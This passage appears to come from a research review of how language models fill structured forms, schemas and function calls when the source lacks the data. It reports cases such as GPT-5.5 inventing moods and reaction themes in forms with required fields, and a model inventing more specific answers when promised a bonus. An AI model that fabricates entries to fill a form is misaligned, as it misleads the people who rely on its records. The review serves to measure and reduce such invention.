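| 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| 38 of 40 | 95% | 83% to 99% |

The effects need intervals too. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that combines the Wilson limits of two rates. In prose, the lower limit for the 40% rate is 26.3%, which is 13.7 points below it, and the upper limit for the 5% rate is 16.5%, which is 11.5 points above it. The lower limit for the effect is then 35 − √(13.7² + 11.5²), or 17 points. The full interval is 17 to 51 points in prose and −4 to 17 points in the table. Combining the limits of these two effects in the same way gives an interval of 9 to 48 points for the difference between them. These counts support the claim that the instruction removes more inventions in prose than in the table,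 but they don't show whether it has any effect in the table.

This calculation treats the four cells as independent, although all four use the same 40 notes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired analysis for such data because it usually gives narrower ranges. They accept the unpaired version as an easier alternative.

The instruction may be equally strong in both formats, despite the 30-point difference in its effect. In prose, it cut the odds of an invention from 16:24 to 2:38, a factor of nearly 13. In the table, the same factor would reduce a true rate of 99.6% to only 95%, because a rate so close to 100% changes by few points even when the odds change a lot. The result of 40 inventions in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of 99.6%. A firm that wants to know how many false prices will reach its database should use the difference in points. A researcher who wants to know whether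 the instruction is weaker in tables needs a form that puts less pressure on the model to answer, so that it invents a price about half the time without the instruction.

### How the results can mislead

The prose prompt should name every field in the form, because otherwise the two may cover different information. A model can fully answer "What do the suppliers charge?" with Kettering's and Dunmore's prices, but a table with a row for Orrell's also covers that supplier. Similarly, a short prose answer can easily leave out the quote and some of the themes that Usman's schema requires.

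Text inside the schema can also change a model's answers. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, gave models the correct definitions of four categories in the system prompt and the wrong definitions in the schema's field description. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 100% to 73% with reasoning off, though GPT-4.1 lost about 3 points. If the schema describes `price` as "the supplier's best current price", the prose prompt needs the same words.

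A prompt can also hint that a field should be left blank. De and Pavuluri found that Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the neutral transcripts when the prompt called abstaining "fully acceptable and often correct", but on 58% without that encouragement. The other six models' abstention rates barely changed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of 42,845 outputs, permission to abstain lowered the rate of invented citations in every group of questions.

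An escape value may also act as a hint, because including "insufficient_evidence" in a schema implies that evidence may be missing. Any difference in results between the two schemas would then combine the effect of the hint with the effect of allowing a blank. Adding "Some notes do not give every price" to every prompt, including those for the twins, makes the comparison fairer.

The source can contain hints too. The manager writes that Orrell's haven't given a price but doesn't mention a contact for Dunmore. Usman's tickets include a notice that the call was not transcribed, whereas the social media posts come without replies or any notice that replies are missing. A test that includes only gaps the source mentions may underestimate how often a model fills unmentioned ones, so it should include both kinds, with results reported separately.

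Hidden system prompts are harder to control. Usman reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through command-line coding tools, which may add instructions, and argues that these would reduce the measured effect of the form. That is plausible but untested, and the instructions could just as well push a model towards complete, valid output. The GPT-5.2 invoice reader in *Structured output generating meaningless data* invented values on the test page but not through the API, which shows why the route matters. Testers can remove much of the doubt by using the same route as the finished product and writing the system prompt themselves.

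Running one note 40 times gives much weaker evidence than running 40 notes once each. The repeated runs show only how the model treats that note, and if the software always picks the most likely token, all 40 outputs may be nearly identical. Using notes from the same template causes a milder version of this problem. If 40 notes came from eight templates and the model always treated notes from the same template alike, the test would effectively have eight trials, and the lower limit for a perfect score would drop from 91% to 68%.

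The correction can be large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals computed by resampling whole groups of related trials were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found standard errors more than three times as large after accounting for groups, and advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. Usman reports 53 trials for Claude Opus 4.8 from two pooled runs over 40 posts, so some posts must be counted twice.

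Small samples also leave the true rate uncertain, even when the model invents an entry in every trial. Usman used 20 trials per cell for the support tickets and 10 per model for the instruction test. Ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and twenty in twenty with one as low as 84%. Detecting small effects takes even more trials. If the supplier test had 100 notes per cell and the table rates stayed at 100% and 95%, the range for the instruction's effect would be about 0.3 to 11 percentage points, which barely excludes zero.

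## What a controlled comparison of prose and forms found

Usman tested thirteen models on the series of formats and published the results in July 2026. GPT-5.5's answers changed the most between formats. When asked in prose how people had reacted to a social media post with no visible replies, it made up a reaction in 1 of 40 answers. With a JSON form whose fields were all required, it made one up in all 40. With a form that also accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null, it made up none.

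In the form with required fields, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The field's fixed list of options had no "unknown", and "mixed" may have been the closest choice, but that doesn't explain the three themes.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained an invented reaction. The first nine models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them). The number before the B in each of their names is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. Each rate covers 40 outputs, except the two form rates for Claude Opus 4.8, which cover 53. The last column gives the change from prose to required fields in percentage points.

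| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
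| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused all 40) | −55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

### How much of this the form explains

Ten of the thirteen models invented reactions in 100% of their answers when the form had required fields, and Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The prose results support that conclusion for GPT-5.5 but much less for the other nine. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much.

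Newcombe's method, used earlier for the supplier test, gives a range for each model's rise from prose to required fields. The range is 84 to 100 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 19 to 50 for Gemma 4 e4B, 5 to 32 for Mistral 7B and 1 to 26 for Gemma 4 26B. The rise for each of the other six open-weight models was 8 points or less, too small to distinguish from no change with 40 outputs per cell.

Forms may still affect those six models. A model that invents a reaction in every prose answer can't do worse in a form, and how often it invents one in prose depends partly on the prompt. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask about an overseas degree, an English test score and a grade average when the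 material doesn't cover grades.

With no instruction to stay within the material, Haiku made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama did for 90%. After Mohammadi added one instruction to answer only from the material and say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Both models can therefore avoid unsupported claims in prose, and a prose prompt with a similar instruction might have shown a much larger effect of the form on the open-weight models.

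The forms in the two form columns both require JSON, but only one has escape values. Removing the escape values raised GPT-5.5's rate from 0% to 100% and Gemma 4 26B's from 60% to 100%. For Gemma 4 e4B and Mistral 7B, most of the rise came with the switch from prose to JSON, even though the form let them enter "insufficient_evidence". Adding escape values to a form would therefore have done little for these two models.

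Usman writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape values, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma 4 26B inventing less often in the form that had them than in prose. Barali and Paudel also found that some open-weight models use such an option. When models could enter "N/A" in lists with an enforced minimum length, the share of padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0%, although the two smallest models barely used "N/A". Models from the best-known companies don't always use the escape values either. Sonnet still invented reactions in 90% of outputs when the form included them, and Haiku did in 58%.

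Required fields affected the three Claude models differently from GPT-5.5. Haiku invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers but in none of the forms with required fields. It refused to fill in those forms every time and explained why it couldn't do so honestly. Sonnet invented reactions at about the same rate in all three formats. Opus's rate rose, as GPT-5.5's did, but only from 0% to 13%.

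A language model judged the prose answers, while a program scored the forms, so some of the smaller differences may come from the scoring. In Mohammadi, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as the judge of the same answers, Haiku's measured rate of unsupported claims rose from 71% to 85%, and its apparent lead over Llama in overall accuracy disappeared. A different judge could similarly alter the 65% for Gemma 4 e4B or the 55% for Haiku in the table. It couldn't plausibly remove GPT-5.5's jump, because the original judge would have to be wrong about nearly all 40 prose answers.

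### Which fields GPT-5.5 invented

Usman repeated the comparison with the 20 support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 produced the same pattern as before: no inventions in prose, none in the form with escape values, and at least one in every form with required fields. This time the results are also available for each field:

| Field | Type of field | Outputs with an invented entry | 95% Wilson interval |
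|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

The 100% for whole outputs therefore comes from a single field. GPT-5.5 entered a mood such as "frustrated" in one field and "no quote available" in another field of the same record. According to the paper's abstract, the model "quotes customers it never heard", but it didn't do so in any of these 20 outputs.

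Usman concludes from the field results that models invent entries most often in fields that leave no room for a disclaimer. A model can note missing evidence in a free-text field, but not in a closed list that lacks an option such as "unknown".

The sentiment and quote fields fit this rule well. The complaints field fits less well. Usman says a disclaimer can't go in a closed list or a list with a minimum length, but a list of text entries can include "no complaints recorded", and GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints in 17 of 20 outputs. It did less well with the posts, where it invented themes.

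The rule is also based on one model and one field of each type. Those fields differ in content as well as type, since guessing that a customer is frustrated requires less invention than making up the customer's words. To test whether type or content explains the result, a tester could ask for the mood in free text and for the complaint as a choice from a closed list. If the rule is right, GPT-5.5 should invent complaints and no longer invent moods.

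Giving a model room for a disclaimer isn't always enough, either. In the tests with enforced decoding, five open-weight models never used null in the free-text field for a representative reaction, although the form allowed it.

### Why the Claude models did better on support tickets

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus invented nothing about the untranscribed calls in any of the three formats. Sonnet showed the greatest contrast, since it had made up reactions to the posts in 98% of its prose answers and 90% of its forms. When the ticket included a transcript, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every required field correctly in 20 out of 20 trials, so the Claude models weren't simply rejecting the ticket form.

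Usman suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Safety training may have taught the models that attributing invented words to a particular person is harmful, while describing the mood of a crowd is ordinary summary. Alternatively, the problem may be more obvious in the ticket form because it requires a verbatim quote, whereas the form for posts requires themes.

The second reading has two weaknesses. The form for posts has a field for a representative reaction, and that field also requires something close to a quote. Sonnet's rates also differ just as sharply in prose, where there is no quote field. The first reading fits the prose results better, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check what Sonnet learned in training.

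A simpler explanation is that only the tickets include a note about what is missing, and a model may handle a gap better when the source mentions it. Adding a line such as "replies not available" to the posts would show how much of the difference comes from the note.

Whatever the reason, a low rate on one kind of document is poor evidence about another. The wording of the prompt can also change the rate greatly. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) gave three models 40 tasks in planning where and how to insert a gene into human DNA. Each task called for six quantities that only specialised software could supply, such as the expected number of insertions in the wrong place. Without that software, each model invented between 97.1% and 100% of the 240 quantities. When Ali and colleagues told the models not to fabricate, two invented none and the smallest invented five.

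### What an honest refusal costs

Haiku's 0% with required fields came from 40 explanations in prose, not 40 accurate records. A program that automatically reads the output and expects JSON would report an error for each one, as it would if the service had failed.

Suppose a company sends 1,000 tickets through such a system and 100 of them have no transcript. If the model behaves as Haiku did, the company gets 900 records and 100 errors. If it behaves as GPT-5.5 did, the company gets 1,000 records, and 100 of them contain a made-up mood that nobody has a reason to check. Investigating the errors takes more work at first, but the company can fix them.

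In the main table, only GPT-5.5 with the form that had escape values avoided both inventions and broken outputs. Opus with required fields, like Haiku, mostly broke the format. Of its 53 outputs, 39 did so and about seven contained inventions. About seven others remain, and Usman counts a small share of Opus's outputs as honest answers in JSON.

For some tickets, Opus ignored the requested fields and returned a small JSON record of its own, with a status field set to "insufficient_data" and another field for the reason. Usman, who hadn't planned for this, calls it a structured refusal and recommends training models to produce one when they can't fill in a required field honestly.

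A structured refusal is easier to handle than a paragraph of prose because a program can read the status and send the ticket to a person. It still fails validation against the original schema because the required fields are missing. The company's software has to check for a refusal before it rejects the record, and its developers have to know what the refusal will look like. Opus chose its own field names, and another model, or Opus on another run, might choose different ones. A system that enforces the schema during decoding would block the refusal unless the schema included it as an alternative.

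### How far the results reach

One independent researcher designed, ran and scored the experiment. It covers two kinds of English document, both generated from templates. Usman expects similar results for medical records, code reviews and incident reports but hasn't tested them. The experiment doesn't measure how often real documents lack the data that a form requires, so nobody can convert the 100% for GPT-5.5 into an error rate for a working system.

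The main table gives a 95% interval of 0% to 7% for Opus in prose, which fits 53 outputs but not the stated 40. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions, but it makes the Opus figures less reliable. Hidden instructions in the command-line tools may also have affected the rates for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models.

No direct replication of *PhantomFill* appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is by Barali and Paudel, who tested open-weight models on real documents and varied the required length of a list. They point out that Usman's inputs contain no true items for the list, so every entry has to be invented, whereas a real document contains other text the model can copy. They did not test closed models such as GPT-5.5 but suggest that these may pad lists less, citing the 3 of 20 outputs with invented complaints.

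OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in Usman's table. Three studies measure how later models handle missing information, but none compares prose with a form that has no escape values.

The closest test is Rocchia (2026), *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*. The study used 100 logs in which an AI agent had sent a database query needed to answer the user's question but never received the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, had to answer the question in prose and then add a JSON record to the same output. One version of the schema had room only for findings, while a longer version also had a section for anything unresolved.

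Some of the prose answers mentioned the missing results as a caveat. The record repeated that caveat in 2 of 18 such cases with the findings-only schema and in 26 of 26 with the longer schema. As with GPT-5.5, the prose mentioned the gap, but a form with no obvious place for it usually left it out. The comparison is exploratory, however, and the schemas differed in much more than one section, since the longer one had about nine times as much text.

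In all 70 cases where the prose left the gap out, the record left it out too, despite having a section for unresolved matters. Across the 100 logs, the model wrote in 70 of the longer records that nothing remained open. It wrote the prose answer first and may have copied from it. Usman asked for prose and forms in separate outputs, so an honest prose answer couldn't influence the form in the same way.

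Escape values also worked less reliably for another GPT-5.6 model. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with celebrities. A text might say only that the person had joined a choir and practised every evening. The models had to choose the person's occupation, age group, country and gender from closed lists that each included "cannot_determine", and the prompt told them to use only the text.

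GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled the gaps with facts about the celebrity. It entered the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when the same text used a made-up name, and the celebrity's age group 14.9 points more often. Of these entries, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have caught them. When Wang and Song added a sentence promising a bonus for every specific answer, the rate of such entries rose by 12.4 points.

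GPT-5.5 had used the escape values for all of Usman's posts, but the posts were made up, so its training data couldn't have included their replies. A test that uses only made-up people and companies may therefore miss entries that a model invents by drawing on its training data. The firm testing its supplier table should include some well-known suppliers.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini et al., 2026) compared later models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian clinics. GPT-5.6 correctly left 93% of the absent fields blank, while Claude Opus 5 left 79% blank. Because the models in this test could leave a field blank, the fairer comparison is with the form that had escape values. On that form, GPT-5.5 also did slightly better than Opus 4.8, with invention rates of 0% and 9%. The opposite result in the main table, where Opus 4.8 invented far less than GPT-5.5, was for required fields.

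## How often blanks get filled in document extraction and function calls

Usman wrote test documents with deliberate gaps, but several benchmarks test models on material with unplanned gaps, such as ordinary invoices, tax returns and travel requests. Most of these benchmarks count filled blanks together with misread numbers, missed entries and differences in wording, so their scores rarely show how much a model invented.

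### Blank fields on dense forms

Zhang and colleagues use the term "over-extraction" for inventing a value for a blank field. In one of their examples, a one-page payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme, lists three claims. The schema has a status field for each claim and another for each service line within a claim. The page gives a status only for the claims, so the status of each line should be null.

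Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool, correctly returned null for the two line statuses in the example. Datalab, a commercial extraction service, copied each claim's status into the line below it, giving "APPROVES" for one and "DENIES" for the other. GPT-5.4 Nano filled both with part of a section heading, cut off mid-word. Datalab's entries may well be true, since an insurer that approves a claim has probably approved the service in it, but the page doesn't record that.

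The benchmark's scoring penalises these entries. It combines precision, the share of returned values that are correct, with recall, the share of expected values that the system found. Every single-value field counts towards both, even when the document leaves it blank, so a correct null earns full credit. An invented value, a misread value and a null where the document has a value all lower precision and recall by the same amount. For these fields, the final score is therefore the share that the system got right.

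As a result, a system can score badly without inventing anything. Another example in the benchmark shows twelve fields from a Texas form on disposing of water from oil and gas wells. Gemma 4 26B got six of them wrong. It left one empty, put four real numbers in the wrong rows and wrote "3" where the form has "3 MILES".

A system that fills every blank can also score well if the form has few blanks. Annotators recorded 16,534 fields in the benchmark's scanned forms and tax documents. About 16% of these have no marked location on the page, mostly because the field is blank. A system that read every printed value correctly and invented values for the others would still score about 84%.

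The real share of blanks is probably higher. The benchmark includes 18 sets of tax return documents whose schemas have more than 1,300 fields each, or over 24,000 in total, so the annotators' 16,534 records can't cover every blank.

Across all dense documents, the 14 systems scored between 54.4% and 95.5%. The best version of LlamaExtract, a commercial service, came first, just ahead of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool at 95.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.5% and GPT-5.4 Nano 76.4%. These scores don't measure blank fields separately, and some are low because a system returned no output for some documents, each of which then scored zero. Gemini returned nothing for any of the 35 documents with the largest schemas.

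The high scores limit how common over-extraction can be. If a system gets 95% of the fields right on an average document, it can't have invented values for more than about 5% of them. But the conditions were favourable, because Zhang and colleagues told the general-purpose models to use null for anything the document didn't contain. The test therefore resembles Usman's form with escape values more than the one with required fields.

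Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, so they have a commercial interest in the ranking. They have published the data and scoring code, which lets others check it. For ordinary business documents, they used a value, or null, as the provisional correct answer when several extraction systems agreed on it. If all the systems filled a blank with the same plausible value, the benchmark could treat the invention as correct. This is less likely on the scanned forms, where a person reviewed every field.

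### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared how often the models followed the schema with how often they entered the right values. Most of the texts came from Wikipedia, and the rest were text versions of scanned documents and recorded meetings.

On the 5,000 Wikipedia records, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values exactly matched the reference answers.

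In Singh and colleagues' detailed results, sixteen models followed the schema more than 97% of the time on the Wikipedia records but got 17% to 25% of values wrong. Singh and colleagues give the range for such models as 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema only 85.8% of the time. The benchmark counts every value in a record that breaks the schema as wrong, so these records account for about 14 of that model's 31 percentage points.

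These figures show that a valid format doesn't make the content true. They don't measure invention, mainly because the questions have answers, which Singh and colleagues describe as already present in the text given to the model. Unless a test deliberately includes fields with no answer in the text, a model that invents entries for such fields could score the same as one that leaves them blank.

The scoring is also strict about wording and structure. "First of December" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "December 1st", and so does "United States" if the reference answer is "American". For the Wikipedia records, an answer loses credit for all its values, including the correct ones, if its set of fields and list items differs too much from the reference, and one extra item in a short list can be enough.

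Among the errors that remain, some are closer to invention than others. In one record, the text described a person as a "country music artist" and a model wrote "American country music artist", adding a nationality that the text didn't give. In another, participants in a meeting discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35". Singh and colleagues call both hallucinations, but the second is a copying error, because the meeting did supply an age range. Adding an escape value to the schema wouldn't prevent it.

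### Catch-all fields and absent prescription details

Some models fill optional fields without inventing anything. In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a dataset on cold spraying, which makes or repairs parts by firing metal powder at a surface so fast that it sticks without melting. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract experiments from scientific papers, with 144 fields for each experiment. People then relabelled the papers most likely to contain mistakes and a random sample of 20 others.

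The schema included fields such as "Powder Morphology Other" for relevant facts that didn't fit anywhere else. When there was nothing new to add, human labellers left these fields empty more often than the model, which frequently filled them with summaries of facts it had already entered in other fields.

This looks like template completion pressure, since the model filled an empty slot with text that nobody needed. But the summaries repeated information from the paper, so they were redundant rather than invented. Price and colleagues don't say how often this happened. A field name like "Other" also doesn't make clear that the field should normally be empty, and the model may have treated a summary as a reasonable answer.

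Correct blanks can raise a score. In the random sample, the model's accuracy was 94.55% across all fields, but when Price and colleagues left out the empty fields, precision was 84.95% and recall was 79.07%. About 15% of the entries the model made therefore disagreed with the human labels. These can include redundant summaries, misread values and inventions, which the study doesn't separate.

One group of fields in the same dataset could serve as a test with known blanks. Papers often give the dimensions of a test specimen only in a drawing. The human labellers could see the drawings, but o4-mini received only the text. Accuracy for the width of the specimen's narrow section was 60.87%, compared with 94.55% for all fields. Price and colleagues attribute the low figure to the missing drawings, but don't report whether the model left the width blank or guessed it. A blank would be the right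 response to the text alone, but the comparison with human labels would count it as an error.

The prescription test by Somil and colleagues is a more direct measure because it counts how often models filled in fields that were absent from the page. GPT-5.6 filled in 7% of them and Claude Opus 5 filled in 21%. At these rates, if a prescription lacks five requested details and the model treats each one independently, GPT-5.6 would fill in at least one about 30% of the time and Opus 5 about 69%.

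An invented entry can matter more on a prescription than in a materials dataset. If the doctor didn't write how long to take a drug and the model enters "7 days", a pharmacist who sees only the record has no reason to check with the doctor.

### Arguments the user never gave

Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant, "Order some paper from Dunmore." The assistant can call an ordering function that requires a supplier and a number of boxes. The manager has named the supplier but not the quantity, so the quantity is a known blank. The honest response is to ask how many boxes to order. If the assistant enters 10 instead, the call is valid and Dunmore will probably deliver ten boxes.

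Models should find it easier to avoid inventing required function arguments than required form fields, for two reasons. A model doesn't normally have to make the call, so it can reply in prose even if the function has no escape value. And in a conversation, unlike in most document extraction, somebody is there to supply the missing information.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use that opportunity. The researchers gave 17 models requests in English, French and Spanish, each with a description of a function and its arguments. In the basic version, the user's request contained every value the function needed. Other versions left out one of these values, added irrelevant information, or required the model to convert a value, for example from pounds to kilograms.

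A program checked that the model had chosen the right function and supplied the right arguments, with no extra ones. It accepted numbers within 5% of the correct value. If two pieces of text didn't match exactly, a language model decided whether they meant the same thing.

All the changes made the calls less accurate, and removing a value caused the largest drop on average. Le Jeune and colleagues report that models tended to invent the missing argument instead of withholding the call. That supports the comparison with forms, but they don't report what share of the failed calls contained an invented value, and they combine the results for all 17 models. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and most of the models they tested are now several generations old.

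The conversion requests show why that share matters. One user asks for Argentinian restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the function requires coordinates. The latitude in the example answer is wrong by about two degrees. The user gave a location, so the argument wasn't missing. The error came from a wrong fact about the world, and asking the user for the coordinates would be an odd way to fix it.

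Alkhouli and colleagues do report a number for each model, but it measures something different. They had people write 109 conversations between a user and an assistant, including the assistant's function calls. They cut each conversation at the points where the assistant made a call and had a model make the call instead. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each argument had a basis in the conversation.

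| Source of the function calls | Arguments judged valid |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% |
| Nova Pro | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% |

The judge rejected 27.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arguments, but that figure probably overstates how many the model invented. The judge also rejected 16.9% of the arguments written by people, who presumably invented few of them. Some of these rejections occur because the judge's instructions define any value not explicitly mentioned in the conversation as a hallucination. Under this rule, if a user asks for a flight to Sydney and the model enters the airport code SYD, the judge should reject the code even though it follows from the request.

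The denominator is also unclear. According to the paper's text, the rate covers only arguments in calls to the correct function, but the printed formula divides by the arguments in all calls. Under the formula, choosing the wrong function would also lower the rate, so a model like Claude 3 Haiku could have a low score partly because it often chose the wrong function.

The design also gives models few chances to invent missing arguments. At each cut, a person had decided that the assistant could make a call, so the conversation usually contained the information needed for it. Only 11 of the 109 conversations were written to include a request that lacked a required argument.

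A second part of the benchmark comes closer to testing whether models ask for information. It covers 663 points in the conversations, including 110 where the human-written assistant asked the user for information. The prompt told models that they could ask for anything a function required. Alkhouli and colleagues found that models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, tended to make calls where the human-written assistant had asked a question or given the user information. But a premature call may not contain an invented argument, because the human-written assistant may have asked only for confirmation.

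For a better test, a developer could write complete requests, remove one required value from each and record whether the model:

- asks for the value
- declines to make the call without asking
- makes the call without the argument
- makes the call with an invented value
- makes some other mistake, such as calling the wrong function

The complete requests serve as matched controls and would expose a model that asks the user questions even when nothing is missing. Another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, includes a set of conversations with missing arguments, which Alkhouli and colleagues describe as designed to make the model ask for them.

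### Which rates can be compared

Even in a well-designed test, the same outputs can produce very different percentages depending on the denominator. A model given 100 ordering requests with the quantity removed might ask for the quantity 50 times, invent one 40 times and call the wrong function 10 times. It would have invented a value in 40% of requests, and inventions would make up 80% of its failures. If each of its 50 calls had four arguments, 20% of the arguments would be invented.

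The published figures differ in the same way:

| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, dense documents | Correct values and correct nulls | All fields, filled or blank | 54% to 96% |
| Singh and colleagues, Wikipedia records | Exact matches | Values in the reference answers | 69% to 83% |
| Price and colleagues, random sample | Entries that agree with human labels | Fields that contain a value | 85% |
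| Alkhouli and colleagues | Arguments with a basis in the conversation | Arguments in function calls | 36% to 72% |
| Somil and colleagues | Fields left blank | Fields absent from the prescription | 79% and 93% |
| Usman, GPT-5.5 with required fields | Outputs with at least one invention | Tickets without a transcript | 100% |

Only the last two rows are about blanks alone, and one counts fields while the other counts whole outputs. Usman gives results for individual fields, so we can convert the whole-output figure to a rate per field. GPT-5.5 filled 23 of the 60 blank fields in the 20 tickets, or 38%. The table shows 100% for the same outputs.

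With escape values, GPT-5.5 filled none of the 60 blanks in generated tickets, while GPT-5.6 filled 7% of the blanks in prescriptions. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is worse, because the prescriptions were real documents, and a model can misread a mark on a page as an entry, which can't happen with a generated ticket. Comparing GPT-5.6 with Opus 5 is more reliable because both models read the same prescriptions.

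To estimate how many invented entries will reach a database, a developer needs to know how many fields are blank in the firm's own documents and how often the model fills them. If 160 of every 1,000 fields are blank, as on the forms that Zhang and colleagues' annotators checked, a model that fills 7% of blanks will produce about 11 unsupported entries, and one that fills 21% will produce about 34. Either model could still score above 95% on a test that counts every field.

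## When the model invents whole rows or pads a list

A model can also add a whole record that the source doesn't contain, like Calder Vale Paper in the supplier table. Three kinds of layout can encourage this:

- **Numbered empty rows.** Each row the model completes sets a pattern, which makes another complete row a more likely continuation than a blank one.
- **A requested count**, such as "list ten suppliers". The number gives the model a target, whatever the note contains.
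- **An open table**, with column headings but no set length. After every row, the model has to choose between writing another and ending the table, and it can stop too late or too early.

Real forms often combine these. The office manager's table had five empty rows, and five is also a count.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gave older models the start of a numbered list to continue. One prompt read "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." on the next line. The rings have five colours. None of the 95 questions had more than 15 answers, so at least ten of the 25 places had no correct answer. As a list went on, the models moved from correct answers to invented ones, and then to repeating themselves. Within one model family, the larger models repeated less and invented more. One larger model, Llama 3 70B, more often ended the list early or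 changed the subject.

That prompt makes a false claim about the number of answers and starts a numbered list, so the results don't show what empty rows do by themselves. No published experiment appears to separate the two effects. A tester could separate them by giving the model notes that name three suppliers and asking it to fill in each of four versions of a form: column headings only, headings with the words "list five suppliers", five blank rows, and five numbered blank rows. Notes that name five suppliers would serve as controls. If the blank rows produce more invented suppliers than the words do, the layout adds pressure beyond that of the requested number.

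To test the pattern effect as well, the tester can start the model's answer with three correct rows and record how likely the model is to end the table there. Barali and Paudel planned a similar measurement for lists but left it for later work.

### What a requested count does

Barali and Paudel ran a clean experiment on counts. They took 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job adverts and medical case reports, and established how many items of a given kind each one contained. They asked eight open-weight models to list the items, with or without specifying how many. In the schema versions without added wording, the instruction stayed the same ("List all the requests", for emails) and only the minimum or maximum length of the list changed.

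The table covers documents that contained fewer items than the number, which was three or five.

| How the request gave the number | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to" a number, in words | 42.7% |
| A plain number in words, such as "List 5 requests" | 50.9% |
| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% |
| Minimum in the schema, enforced | 90.1% |

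The first row is the open list, where the models decided when to stop. They listed too many entries in about a third of cases, mostly because they mistook other text for the items requested. To exclude these errors, Barali and Paudel looked at documents for which a model had listed exactly the right number of entries when given no target. Adding an unenforced minimum made the model pad 35.2% of these lists, while adding a maximum made it pad 5.0%.

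When documents already contained enough items, adding a minimum made lists slightly shorter on average. The padding therefore comes from the document having too few items to meet the minimum, not just from the prompt including a number. Being accurate without a minimum did little to prevent padding with one. Gemma 4 31B made the fewest overlong lists when it had no number, at 14.4%, but 62.5% of its lists were too long with an unenforced minimum.

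When given a number in words, the models also shortened their longest lists, so average length fell compared with no number, even though more lists exceeded the true count. The wording may explain part of this, since the versions with a number in words replaced the instruction to list everything.

The 90.1% for enforced minimums is less surprising, because the software makes a shorter list nearly impossible. The model can avoid padding only by using fillers or repeating an entry. Even a minimum of one increases padding when the correct list is empty. On documents with no items, the models listed at least one item in 34.9% of outputs when given no number, 42.3% with an unenforced minimum of one, and 82.4% when that minimum was enforced.

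A minimum of one is also the most realistic case. Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas set a minimum of one or more items on a list of text entries or records, but only 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. They chose documents to cover each possible number of items, so their padding rates don't show how often models pad lists in ordinary use.

### Where the extra entries come from

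Most of the padding was real text from the document, unlike the invented themes in Usman's minimum-length lists. One receipt listed a single purchase, but the schema required at least three items. Qwen3.5-9B returned the purchase followed by "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

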